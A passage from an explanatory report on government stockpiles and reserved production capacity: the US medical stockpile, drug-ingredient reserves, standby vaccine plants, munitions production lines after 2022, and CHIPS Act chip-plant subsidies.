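Delivery time depends on where ASPR keeps the goods. Nerve gas can kill within minutes, so ASPR keeps antidotes at more than 1,340 sites around the country. Prepacked containers known as push packages, which make up less than 5 per cent of the stockpile, can reach any part of the United States within 12 hours. They carry a fixed assortment of antibiotics, fluids and bandages, regardless of the emergency. Goods held by vendors take 24 to 36 hours to arrive.

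The 12 hours start when federal officials decide to send the package. Before that, a state usually has to ask for help, and many states didn't know how. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) surveyed the 62 state, local and territorial health departments that receive federal preparedness funding, and all of them replied. They reported trouble finding out what the stockpile contained, requesting goods and coordinating deliveries during both COVID-19 and the mpox outbreak. Their officials were also unsure which federal agency was responsible for what. The main written guidance dated from 2014 and did not reflect ASPR's takeover of the stockpile in 2018.

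The health department has since set up an office to deal with the states and a system for tracking their requests. GAO still wanted the department to define each agency's role and set a procedure for keeping the guidance current. Both steps cost little compared with the goods. As with the oil release of March 2026, time lost before the decision matters as much as time in transit.

### What happened to the masks

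A reserve can fail because used stock isn't replaced, as happened with the stockpile's N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out small particles. The response to H1N1 influenza in 2009 depleted the stock. In the years that followed, the health department repeatedly gave other goods priority over replacing it, according to the Congressional Research Service. From fiscal year 2015 to 2019, the department made no purchase of protective equipment for the stockpile worth more than $1 million. Most of the equipment left at the end of 2019 dated from the H1N1 response and was roughly ten years old.

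The stockpile then held 12.6 million N95 masks. During the pandemic, officials set a goal of 300 million, which they regarded as a 90-day supply. This implies a need for about 3.3 million masks a day. At that rate, the counts that GAO obtained would last for the following numbers of days.

| Date | N95 masks in stock (million) | Days of cover at 3.3 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 12.6 | 4 |
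| October 2020 | 107 | 32 |
| February 2021 | 307 | 92 |
| February 2022 | 626 | 188 |

A four-day supply was too small for a shortage that lasted months. Even though the government was making emergency purchases, the stock took ten months to reach a third of the goal. Some of what the government bought in that time went straight to the states instead.

The Congressional Research Service thinks demand would have exceeded supply even if the stockpile had been fully replenished after 2009, because officials had never planned for a long emergency in every state at once. It describes the stockpile as a "short-term, stopgap buffer". A reserve of 100 million masks would have lasted 30 days at the rate in the table. That would have helped hospitals in March 2020, but masks for the rest of the year had to come from factories.

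In February 2022 the stockpile held twice as many masks as its goal, and they had begun to age. The government gave 400 million of them to the public, starting in January 2022. Ventilators are harder to maintain because they need servicing once or twice a year. ASPR expected to pay a contractor $111 million a year to maintain and store about 158,000 of them, or roughly $700 per machine.

### Storing ingredients instead of finished drugs

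During the pandemic, ASPR also tried to store active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work. An ingredient usually costs less than the finished drug and keeps longer, as President Trump wrote in a 2025 order quoted by Daily Fly. It can also be made into whichever form patients need, such as tablets or syrup for an antibiotic.

The 2020 plan covered 25 ingredients. In March 2022, under a new administration, ASPR reported that it had cancelled the effort, and the stockpile held none of them. Officials said they stopped because other offices were better able to link ingredients to the production of finished medicines. Like crude oil, which must be refined into diesel, a stored ingredient is of little use without a plant that can press it into tablets or fill vials with it.

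Trump's August 2025 order revived the Strategic Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients Reserve, which he described as nearly empty, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Trump executive order directs ASPR to secure stockpiles of critical drug APIs* (2025). He also wrote that American plants make only about 10 per cent, by volume, of the ingredients in the country's medicines. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) sets a target of a six-month supply of the ingredients for about 26 critical drugs, from domestic producers if possible.

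The first ingredients arrived at the end of 2025, according to ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). By September 2026 the agency had initial supplies for painkillers, antibiotics, antidotes, hormones, asthma drugs and corticosteroids. Some of the material comes from price negotiations that also gave drug makers relief from tariffs. In the December 2025 agreements, Merck promised 3.5 tons of the antibiotic ertapenem, GSK 98.8 kilograms of the asthma drug albuterol, and Bristol Myers Squibb about 6.5 tons of the blood thinner apixaban in tablet form. BioSpace could not establish where the companies had made these ingredients (*Big Pharma Tight-Lipped on Details of API Stockpile Deals*, 2026). If they came from abroad, the reserve still protects patients for a time, but refilling it would depend on the same foreign plants.

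On 1 September 2026 Trump announced that several companies would add another 290 tonnes to the reserve, according to IANS's *US builds emergency medicine stockpile*. A total in tonnes doesn't show how close the reserve is to a six-month supply of each drug, because daily doses differ so much. At the usual adult dose of a gram a day, 3.5 tons of ertapenem is enough for about 3.5 million days of treatment. Apixaban patients usually take 10 milligrams a day, so 6.5 tons is enough for about 650 million days of treatment.

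The promised apixaban also may not have been delivered. In the same month, ASPR listed anticoagulants, the class that includes apixaban, among the ingredients it was still considering for future acquisition, though it may simply count Bristol Myers Squibb's tablets separately.

### How much a second supplier helps

A buyer can protect against a failing supplier by holding a six-month reserve or by adding a second supplier. The two options can be compared using the simple model of a generic injectable cancer drug in *Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Reliability and Effects on Drug Shortages* (Tucker and Daskin, 2021).

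The drug needs an ingredient supplier, a plant and a production line inside the plant, each of which is either working or shut. Tucker and Daskin estimated from American shortage records that a supplier works for an average of 17.3 years before it fails and then takes 1.2 years to recover, so it is available for 17.3 ÷ (17.3 + 1.2), or 93.5 per cent of the time. A plant runs for 28.2 years and takes 0.8 years to recover, so it is available 97.2 per cent of the time. A production line runs for 8.5 years and takes about one month to recover, so it is available 99.1 per cent of the time.

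A lean chain has only one of each, so all three have to work at once. Multiplying the three percentages gives 90 per cent as the share of time they do, so the drug is short the other 10 per cent. Staff who handle shortages at a large health system had observed about the same share.

With a second supplier, the ingredient runs out only if both are down together. Each is down 6.5 per cent of the time, so both are down about 0.4 per cent of the time (6.5 per cent of 6.5 per cent). Expected shortages fall to 4 per cent. Tucker and Daskin also tried halving the rate of disruption, for instance through better quality control, and doubling the speed of recovery.

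| Supply chain | No other change | Half the disruptions, or recovery twice as fast | Both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Backup line | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Backup plant | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Backup supplier | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Backup supplier and plant | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A lean chain with both improvements still has shortages 3 per cent of the time. A chain with a backup supplier needs only one of the improvements to get down to 2 per cent. The supplier is the best thing to duplicate because it takes the longest to recover.

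Some improvements make shortages rarer but longer. In the lean chain, a shortage occurs after 4.7 years on average and lasts six months. With a backup line, the average wait rises to 10.5 years, but the shortage lasts a year because only the long faults remain. A hospital that sized its stock for a six-month shortage would face fewer shortages but be less prepared for each one.

Tucker and Daskin left stocks out of their model, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much an ingredient reserve would reduce shortages. If recovery times follow an exponential distribution, as they assume, most outages are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. Six months of ingredients would then cover all of the outage in about a third of supplier failures. If the reserve is full whenever a failure begins, expected shortages drop from 10 to about 8 per cent. That is a smaller gain than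 the drop to 4 per cent from a second supplier, partly because supplier outages average more than 14 months. Neither measure helps when the plant itself has failed.

The model assumes that failures are independent of one another, which favours the second supplier in the comparison. If both suppliers buy the same starting material from one country and that country stops exporting it, only the reserve still helps.

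Data from the pandemic suggest that the assumption can fail badly. *Drug Supply Shortages* (Lyons, 2026) summarises University of Pittsburgh research on what happened after manufacturers or pharmacists reported a supply problem with a drug. The researchers counted a shortage if purchases fell by at least a third within six months. Between 2017 and 2021, shortages followed 13.7 per cent of reports, compared with 4.1 per cent for similar drugs without a reported problem. From February to April 2020, the figures were 34.2 and 9.5 per cent. Many problems occurred at once, and shortages were more common even among drugs with no reported problem.

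The 13.7 per cent figure means that most reported disruptions did not become national shortages on this definition, probably because competitors or existing stocks filled the gap. The drug in Tucker and Daskin's lean chain has a single producer and no stock, so their results describe the most exposed medicines rather than typical ones.

Although a second supplier is very effective, many makers of generic injectables don't have one. Hospitals buy these drugs at prices close to the cost of making them, so a firm that pays for a backup may never earn the money back. Public programmes now carry some of that cost. ASPR is working with 14 companies on domestic production of more than 30 critical medicines or their ingredients. It reports that epinephrine, an emergency treatment for severe allergic reactions, is again being made in the United States after almost four decades of exclusively foreign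 manufacture.

### Paying for a vaccine plant that may never run

The United States tried to reserve vaccine capacity well before the EU did. In 2012 the health department contracted for three centres that would work on products against biological threats and switch to pandemic vaccines in an emergency. Emergent BioSolutions ran one in Baltimore, Texas A&M University led another, and the drug company Novartis ran the third in North Carolina. Emergent's initial contract was worth $163 million.

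In 2020 the government placed a $628 million order, mostly to reserve production space at the Baltimore plant, which began making the active substance of Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccines. In early 2021 material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. The plant stopped production in April at the FDA's request and resumed in July. The government ended the contract that November. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that the company's manufacturing failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

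The government had already paid for the building, and the plant started up within months, but it lacked a reliable way to make two vaccines side by side at full scale. German lignite power plants had to show that they could reach full output before they entered the reserve. A vaccine plant is harder to test because a trial run has to produce batches that a regulator would accept. The plant in North Carolina makes seasonal influenza vaccine in ordinary years, which gives its staff regular practice.

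The European scheme, EU FAB, also relies on plants that stay in use. On 30 June 2023 the EU announced a framework contract with four contractors, whose vaccine plants are in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. Together they promised capacity for 325 million doses a year in an emergency, according to *Framework contract signed under EU4Health* (2023), an announcement by HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the programme. Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic* names Pfizer as one of the contractors.

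HaDEA's *EU FAB* (2023) sets out the arrangement's two phases. Between emergencies, the companies reserve capacity, keep their plants up to date and monitor their own supply chains. In a health emergency, the authorities can activate the plants. The EU then has a priority right to have vaccines made there, according to AFMPS's *Call for tender by the European Commission*, a notice from the Belgian medicines agency. This priority matters because governments competed for the same few production lines in 2021.

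HaDEA (2022) invited bids with a budget of €160 million a year. If the companies receive the full amount, the EU pays about 49 cents a year for each dose of annual capacity, and the vaccine costs extra. The plants would deliver the 325 million doses over twelve months, or about 890,000 a day. These plants alone would need almost three years to make two doses for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people, so EU FAB can only supplement what manufacturers sell under ordinary contracts.

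HaDEA promises plants that "can be activated quickly", but a health ministry deciding how much to store needs the start-up time in days. Even a plant that is ready at once cannot start production until someone has developed a vaccine and regulators have authorised it. Because EU FAB covers three technologies, including the mRNA method used for some COVID-19 vaccines, a new vaccine is more likely to suit one of the plants. The companies signed up after the worst of the pandemic had passed, so COVID-19 provides no evidence of how well the scheme works.

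### When to store and when to reserve a plant

Treatments for some threats have to be stockpiled because a standby plant could not start soon enough, however little it cost to keep ready. People who have inhaled anthrax spores need antibiotics before they fall ill, and people exposed to nerve gas need treatment even sooner. Both threats are known and treatments for them exist, so the drugs can be stored in advance.

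Where a delay of a few weeks or months is tolerable, the choice between a stockpile and reserved capacity depends on price and shelf life. EU FAB reserves capacity for 325 million doses at €160 million a year. If a dose costs €20 and keeps for four years, a stockpile of that size would cost €6.5 billion to buy and about €1.6 billion a year to replace, ten times the EU FAB fee. For the same number of tablets that cost €1 each and keep for five years, replacement would cost €65 million a year, well under half the fee. These prices are illustrative and leave out storage, but they show why a government might stockpile antibiotics and still prefer to reserve capacity for an expensive vaccine.

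A new disease reverses the first argument, because nobody can store a vaccine against an unknown virus. The 2021 review of the US stockpile included five types of product that officials wanted but for which no treatment existed. ASPR officials also doubted the value of storing COVID-19 test kits, since a kit detects only one disease. Of the two, only a flexible plant can help in such cases, provided its staff can make the new product reliably.

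Masks, gloves and syringes are an exception because they are useful against many diseases, including unknown ones. They can protect nurses and doctors while scientists develop a vaccine and a plant starts making it. Using 3.3 million masks a day during a six-month wait for new production would require about 600 million masks, slightly fewer than the United States had stockpiled in February 2022.

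A reserved vaccine plant needs a stock of filters, single-use bags and glass vials, which come from other firms. The European Commission expects the EU FAB companies to monitor these supplies, "including stockpiling where necessary", according to Zawya. How long a plant could run in a crisis therefore depends partly on what its owner judged necessary to store.

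## Keeping arms production lines alive between wars

An army can use up munitions in a few weeks of war that take years to replace. In peacetime it buys far fewer, and factories that make shells or missiles have few other customers, so they depend on governments to pay for spare capacity.

### Four ways to pay for the capacity

A government can own the plant and hire a company to run it. GBH's *Plant pleads to stay afloat but Army says no tanks* (2012) describes this arrangement at the only American tank factory, in Lima, Ohio, which General Dynamics operates. The company doesn't have to recover the cost of a half-empty building, and it can't sell the site when orders stop. But state ownership doesn't guarantee enough capacity. The US Army makes its large gun barrels only at the Watervliet Arsenal in New York. By 2024 Ukraine's M777 howitzers needed more than 30 new barrels a month, and Watervliet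 could not keep up. Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026) reports that the Army is now looking for companies that could make up to ten a month within three years.

A government can also close a line and pay to preserve its tools and machines as cold standby capacity. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993) examined whether closed weapons lines could be restarted and suggested steps at shutdown that would make a restart easier. A later RAND study of the C-17 transport aircraft concluded that keeping the special tools lowers the cost of a restart, but may not be worth the money if a restart is unlikely.

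The government can keep a production line running between wars by continuing to order small quantities. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains the three production rates that the Pentagon publishes for its weapons. The minimum sustaining rate is the lowest output that keeps production continuous, so the line doesn't lose its workers and suppliers. The economical rate assumes one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The maximum rate assumes several shifts with existing tools.

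Weapons made at the minimum sustaining rate are expensive because the plant's fixed costs are spread over few units. Suppose a missile plant costs $100 million a year to keep open, plus $1 million in labour and parts for each missile. Each missile then costs $3 million if the plant makes 50 a year, but $1.25 million if it makes 400.

Finally, a government can subsidise capacity beyond what its regular orders require. The US Army spent $36 million to set up a plant in Parsons, Kansas, that will be able to fill and pack 12,000 shells a month (Chambers 2026, *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*). Companies rarely build such capacity at their own expense. According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, the number of prime contractors in American aerospace and defence fell from 51 to 5 after the Cold War, and the industry came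 to regard spare capacity as wasteful.

### Cold and warm missile lines after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested production lines in very different states of readiness. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt, 2025) compared four guided weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine and then tried to replace.

| Weapon | Production before the invasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger anti-aircraft missile | No US purchase for 18 years | Replacements expected in mid-2026 at the earliest |
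| Javelin anti-tank missile | Needed US and foreign orders combined to reach the minimum sustaining rate | Output up 14% from 2022 to 2024 |
| GMLRS guided rocket | More than 26,000 ordered from 2017 to 2021 | Output up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE interceptor for the Patriot air defence system | More than 1,000 ordered from 2015 to 2021, factory expansion under way | Output up more than 100% |

The Pentagon ordered Stinger missiles within 20 days of receiving the funds and had awarded a $624 million contract by the end of May 2022, but a lack of parts and experienced workers held up production. Suppliers no longer sold some parts of the seeker, which guides the missile to its target, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The original estimate was that production could resume in 2023.

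Running a line at its minimum sustaining rate preserves its skills and suppliers, but those suppliers may also have little spare capacity. The Javelin line, for example, was running when its manufacturer wanted to double output, but the supplier of its rocket motors could not deliver them fast enough.

Loidolt concludes that purchases before the crisis, and the investment that came with them, account for the difference. The comparison fits that view but can't prove it. Four weapons are a small sample, and the Army may have concentrated its purchases on those whose production it already planned to expand. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the maker of the PAC-3 already intended to reach 500 a year, so part of the later growth would have happened anyway.

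### American shell output since 2022

Artillery shells are much simpler than missiles, yet their output has also grown more slowly than planned. In 2022 the United States made about 14,000 shells a month in 155 mm, the standard NATO artillery calibre. The Army's target was 100,000 a month by October 2025. Output had reached 36,000 by March 2026, according to an inspector general's report covered in Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* reports that the Army confirmed the same rate in July.

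Other official figures are higher. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reported 40,000 a month in July 2025, unchanged from almost a year earlier. In February 2026 an Army official said the Army could make 56,000, according to Breaking Defense (2026). He may have meant capacity rather than output, and even his figure was barely more than half the target.

The Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to ЦАМТО's *США не выполнили план по наращиванию производства 155-мм артиллерийских снарядов* (2026), a Russian summary of the inspector general's findings. This figure covers all 155 mm production, so it overstates the cost of the added capacity.

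The hardest stage of shell production to expand has been making the hollow steel bodies, which another factory then fills with explosive and packs. The Army hopes to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but that capacity will not help if it has too few bodies. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for the four plants that make the bodies.

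| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The total of 46,000 is about 10,000 more than the number of finished shells, so there may be delays or losses further along as well.

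The Mesquite plant, which General Dynamics owns and runs, cost the Army $469 million and opened in 2024. To save time, the company adapted machines designed for the M107, a shell from the 1950s, to make bodies for the newer M795. Army officials knew the process was unproven but accepted it because the machines were already available. Two years later, the plant had not made any bodies that met the contract's requirements.

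Under the revised plan, General Dynamics will finish two of the three lines with its own money and make 20,000 bodies a month. Other suppliers are to make another 9,000 by December 2028. With the 71,000 planned at the older plants, that would bring the total to 100,000 a month, more than three years late.

### European subsidies for surge capacity

The European Union has two laws that let it help pay for capacity held in reserve. The Act in Support of Ammunition Production, adopted in July 2023, provided €500 million for companies that make shells, missiles and their ingredients. Companies could use the grants to build or modernise production lines, train workers, or build up reserve capacity for a surge. In March 2024 the European Commission chose 31 projects. About three-quarters of the money was for explosives and the powder that propels shells, then Europe's main bottlenecks.

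The second law, the European Defence Industry Programme, followed in December 2025. It has a budget of €1.5 billion through 2027 and also allows grants for reserved surge capacity. But that budget must also fund joint purchases by member states and other industrial projects, and €300 million of it is for Ukraine's arms industry.

Both laws are better suited to building a production line than to keeping it ready. A one-off grant can pay for a new machine, but the machine needs trained staff and tests every year, whether or not anyone orders shells. EU FAB, the scheme for reserved vaccine plants, pays an annual fee to keep the plants ready. An arms maker with a one-off grant will probably need regular orders from national governments when demand falls.

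Those governments also fund plants directly. France made 30,000 shells of 155 mm calibre in 2022, makes 60,000 a year now, and plans to make 150,000 in 2029. The state and the manufacturer KNDS are sharing the cost of the expansion, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). But the only French company able to make the hollow shell bodies, Les Forges de Tarbes, went into receivership in October 2026. The state is talking to four possible buyers. If none buys the forge, the enlarged plant will have to get its shell bodies from abroad.

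In Germany, the arms maker Rheinmetall built a shell plant at Unterlüß in 15 months and opened it in August 2025. UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026) reports that the plant should make 140,000 shells in 2026 and reach its full capacity of 350,000 a year in 2027. Full capacity is about 29,000 a month, nearly what the Army expected from Mesquite. A new plant can therefore start up within a couple of years, though Rheinmetall was already making such shells elsewhere.

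### What the war with Iran used up

In 2026 the United States fought a 39-day air campaign against Iran, mostly with weapons it already had in stock. CSIS estimates that the United States used about half its Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, and about a third of its Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles. The exact size of the stocks is secret. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* (2026) cites a CNN report that nearly 80 per cent of the THAAD interceptors were gone.

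CSIS estimates that the stocks were large enough for the war and any plausible continuation of it. The danger is that another war, for instance with China, might begin before the United States has replaced what it used. The table combines CSIS's estimates with PAC-3 figures from Small Wars Journal.

| Weapon | Average US purchases a year over the past decade | Used against Iran | Purchases this equals | Back to pre-war stock |
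|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 86 | more than 1,000 | about 12 years | late 2030 |
| PAC-3 MSE | 225 | 1,060–1,430 | 5 to 6 years | after about 3.5 years |
| JASSM | nearly 500 | more than 1,100 | about 2 years | within months to a year |

The Tomahawk and the JASSM are both long-range cruise missiles, and US forces fired similar numbers of them. The Air Force had bought JASSMs steadily, so it had a large stock, a production line already running near its maximum rate, and large deliveries on the way. Tomahawk production, by contrast, was below 200 a year, although the manufacturer wants to be able to make more than 1,000.

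More money can't quickly make up for years of small orders. JASSMs in the 2027 budget should be under contract after six months, with the first arriving 36 months later and the last 11 months after that, a total of almost four and a half years. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for interceptors and long-range missiles more generally.

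The Pentagon has signed seven-year contracts worth $58.6 billion for the PAC-3 and $35.3 billion for THAAD, according to Gulf News. Annual PAC-3 capacity is to rise from roughly 600 to 2,000 by 2030, and THAAD capacity from 96 to 400. The biggest constraint is the supply of solid rocket motors, which also held back Javelin production after 2022. Foreign buyers are also waiting, and only half of new PAC-3s currently go to US forces.

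Commanders can replace some Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles with JDAM guided bombs, which are cheaper, plentiful and equally precise. But an aircraft has to fly over enemy territory to drop them, which puts its crew at greater risk.

### The tank plant in Lima, Ohio

Whether a government should keep a production line open depends partly on arithmetic, and the Army and Congress reached opposite conclusions about the tank plant in Lima, Ohio. By 2012 the Army had enough tanks, and it wanted to stop work on the M1 Abrams in 2013 and resume in about 2016 with an improved version. The plant had not built an Abrams from scratch since 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fat Pentagon budget brings jobs to struggling Ohio tank factory* (2018). Its workers rebuilt old ones at $6 million each. The workforce had already shrunk from 1,250 to 800 in three years.

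The Army and General Dynamics disagreed about the cost of pausing production. In 2011 the Army estimated that closing the line for three years and restarting it would cost $800 million, while General Dynamics estimated $1.3 billion, according to a news report reposted by atkins-philip (2011). A year later both expected the shutdown alone to cost $600 to 800 million. The Army expected reopening to cost about $400 million and General Dynamics almost $1 billion, according to the Toledo Blade's *Lima tank plant faces risk of 3 year production hiatus* (2012). The total was therefore $1.0 to 1.2 billion on the Army's figures and up to $1.8 billion on the company's.

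From 2012 to 2014, Congress funded tank production that the Army had not asked for. The defence bill signed in January 2013 included $136 million for minimal output at the plant in Lima, Ohio, according to KTAR's *Army will keep tanks rolling out of Ohio plant*.

A government should keep a line open if

**yearly sustaining cost × expected idle years < cost of closing and restarting + expected value of earlier output**

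The last term is the value of having weapons sooner if a war begins when the line would otherwise have been closed. If the chance of such a war is 10 per cent, and having the tanks sooner would then be worth $3 billion, this term adds $300 million to the expected benefit of keeping the line open.

Even without that term, Congress appears to have been right if $136 million was the full yearly cost. Three years of minimum production would have cost $408 million, about half the Army's lowest estimate for closing and restarting. But the Army told the Senate that closing would be cheaper than minimum production. It must therefore have expected minimum production to cost more than $800 million over those three years, or more than about $267 million a year.

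An earlier Congressional Budget Office study makes the Army's view plausible. In the early 1990s, *Alternatives for the U.S. Tank Industrial Base* estimated that keeping the tank line open would cost at least $250 million a year, and possibly three times that. Three idle years could therefore cost from $750 million, slightly less than the Army's $800 million, to $2.25 billion, more than even General Dynamics' highest estimate for closing and restarting the line.

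The length of the pause matters just as much. Business Insider reported that Lima was still rebuilding only about one tank a month in 2017, so the lull lasted closer to five years than three. Five years would cost $680 million at $136 million a year, still below the Army's $800 million, but $1.25 billion at $250 million a year. Planners also have to allow for the chance that a closed line will never reopen, in which case the government pays nothing to restart it.

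The Army also argued that the plant would not stand idle even without new American tank orders. According to the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review, Army officials expected tank orders from Saudi Arabia and Egypt, together with work on other armoured vehicles, to keep Lima going until 2016 or 2017. If they were right, Congress was paying for much less than the plant's survival. Supporters of the funding replied that foreign sales need government approval and can fall through.

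The plant survived, partly because it switched some of its work to the Stryker troop carrier. By 2018 it was rebuilding about 11 tanks a month. The rapid increase shows the value of a working plant with experienced staff, but it doesn't show how much of that value came from the tank money and how much from the Stryker work.

### Do contractors gain more than the army?

Critics of the Lima funding saw it as a subsidy for General Dynamics and for Ohio. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Army tank that could not be stopped* reports that the company lobbied hard, and that someone from the company brought a $1,500 cheque to a fundraiser for a member of the House Armed Services Committee, who signed a letter supporting the tank several months later. The member's spokesman said he had always supported it. Mike Turner, an Ohio congressman, called the plant "vital to jobs in Ohio" as well as important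 to soldiers (Office of Rep. Mike Turner, *Turner commends inclusion of funds in NDAA*). At a 2012 hearing, an Army witness warned that tanks would take money from communications networks and aircraft, which the Army needed more (*The Army's tank trap*, 2012).

Defenders can answer that a subsidy may serve a constituency and still be worth its cost, which is why the rule above ignores motives. They can also point to the smaller suppliers. According to CBO, some 18,000 subcontractors and suppliers supported the tank plants in the early 1990s. When GAO questioned 14 of them for *Industrial Base* (1993), 11 had lost sales or laid off staff because of defence cuts. All 14 were still in business, partly because tank production had continued, but eight weren't sure they would remain able to make tank parts.

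This reply is a reason to pay for some production lines, but it isn't evidence that Congress picks the right ones. The United States bought no Stingers and few Tomahawks while it was funding tanks the Army hadn't requested. CSIS notes that missiles do badly in budget negotiations because they are stored in bunkers, while ships, aircraft and tanks stay visible for decades. A plant with hundreds of workers also has more voters behind it than a small maker of rocket motors, even if that maker is the bottleneck.

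Paying a contractor does not guarantee output either. Mesquite is one example, and a new tank shell is another. The shell's contractor delivered 1.5 per cent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026, according to Peck's *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* (2026). A government can reduce this risk by paying for readiness only after a test, as Germany did when it made the owners of lignite plants prove their start-up times. Loidolt recommends writing surge clauses into contracts and paying companies to take part in exercises where they practise increasing output rapidly.

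Governments would also have to compare production lines before deciding which to support. In November 2026, GAO warned that the Pentagon has no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Without such a plan, Congress has little basis for judging whether the $136 million it spent at Lima would have bought more readiness at a rocket motor factory.

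## The CHIPS Act: paying for domestic chip plants

Computer chips sell to nearly every industry, whereas the tank plant in Lima had almost no customers besides the US Army and a few foreign governments. But most chip factories are in Asia. The US share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2022, when the country made none of the most advanced processors on a commercial scale, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). A global chip shortage from 2020 to 2023 hurt makers of cars and medical equipment. In August 2022, during the shortage, President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which provided $39 billion to help companies build or modernise chip plants in the United States and $11 billion for research.

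### How the money reaches a plant

The Department of Commerce can offer a company a grant, a loan or a loan guarantee. Officials estimate how much profit the company would need to invest its own money, and set the award to make up the shortfall in the project's expected profit. Among the first 40 projects, awards covered between 4.6 and 38.8 per cent of expected construction and equipment costs, with a median of 14.2 per cent.

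A separate tax credit is often worth more than the grant. It refunds 35 per cent of qualifying investment if construction begins before the end of 2026. For a $10 billion plant that qualifies in full, the credit is worth $3.5 billion and a grant at the median rate is worth $1.4 billion, so the company pays about $5.1 billion.

Commerce pays each grant in instalments tied to project milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum output. The company pays the bills first and claims the money back after proving it met the milestone. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a company can miss a milestone's expected date without penalty, but it forfeits the instalment if it misses the later due date. If the company hasn't finished the whole project by a final date, Commerce can demand back what it has already paid.

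Since August 2025 Commerce has also taken shares in companies in return for money. The first was Intel, the largest American maker of processors, which gave the government a 9.9 per cent stake for $8.9 billion in grants, $3.2 billion of it from a separate military programme. Commerce dropped all of Intel's unmet milestones and declared its six projects complete, including an Ohio plant that Intel doesn't expect to open until 2030. It did so because Intel had already spent as much on eligible costs as the $7.865 billion it was due under the main programme.

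### Customers pay to keep the plants running

EU FAB pays vaccine makers an annual fee to keep capacity available. The CHIPS Act instead helps pay for a plant once, and the plant must then cover its costs by selling chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, produces chips in Arizona for Nvidia, Apple and AMD, among others, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). Those customers pay for the staff and maintenance, and their orders give the workforce daily practice. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first plant already contributes to TSMC's profits.

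A busy plant, however, has little spare capacity. If foreign supply stops, it can keep making the same chips at the same rate, which reduces the shortage but doesn't end it. A subsidy also doesn't give the public priority access to the chips. Some companies promised the Defense Department such access, but hospitals and carmakers have to rely on their own contracts.

Customer demand also affects which plants open and when. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that Intel postponed its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030 and said it might cancel the plant if it could not find more buyers. TSMC brought forward production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to 2027 because AI companies wanted more chips. In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion to $265 billion. Its CHIPS grants of $6.6 billion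 are about 2.5 per cent of that total, so demand for AI chips probably explains more of the recent expansion than the grants do.

### Progress by 2026

GAO has audited the programme twice, in December 2025 and August 2026.

| | July 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with awards | 19 | 24 (July) |
| Projects | 40 | 49 (July) |
| Grants awarded | $30.9 billion | $31.7 billion (July) |
| Grants paid out | $6 billion | $13.1 billion (April) |

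Intel accounts for $7.865 billion of the money paid out, or 60 per cent. Commerce had paid the other recipients about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion it had awarded them by April, or 22 per cent. Eleven companies had received money for completing 24 milestones. They met about half by the expected date and all by the due date. Another 125 milestones were in progress. Nine of those were already later than expected, though none had reached its due date.

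GAO found that only one project, TSMC's first plant in Arizona, was certified as complete by mid-2025, and that the last milestone is not due until October 2033. The nine projects added since mid-2025 contribute little to chipmaking. Two are for making or packaging chips, and the other seven are for materials, including five by one company that will mine and process metals and make magnets.

Commerce cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided. Most of that was for Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national research centre. Commerce said Natcast had been founded illegally. GAO estimates that the change of plan meant losing at least two years of planning and $64.1 million. Commerce also cancelled one of three $100 million awards for research on packaging, the step that turns a bare chip into a usable part, and had not decided by July whether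 to keep the other two. By late October it had made 19 new research grants, according to CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors*, and it wanted minority stakes in return for four new ones.

### From wafer to finished part

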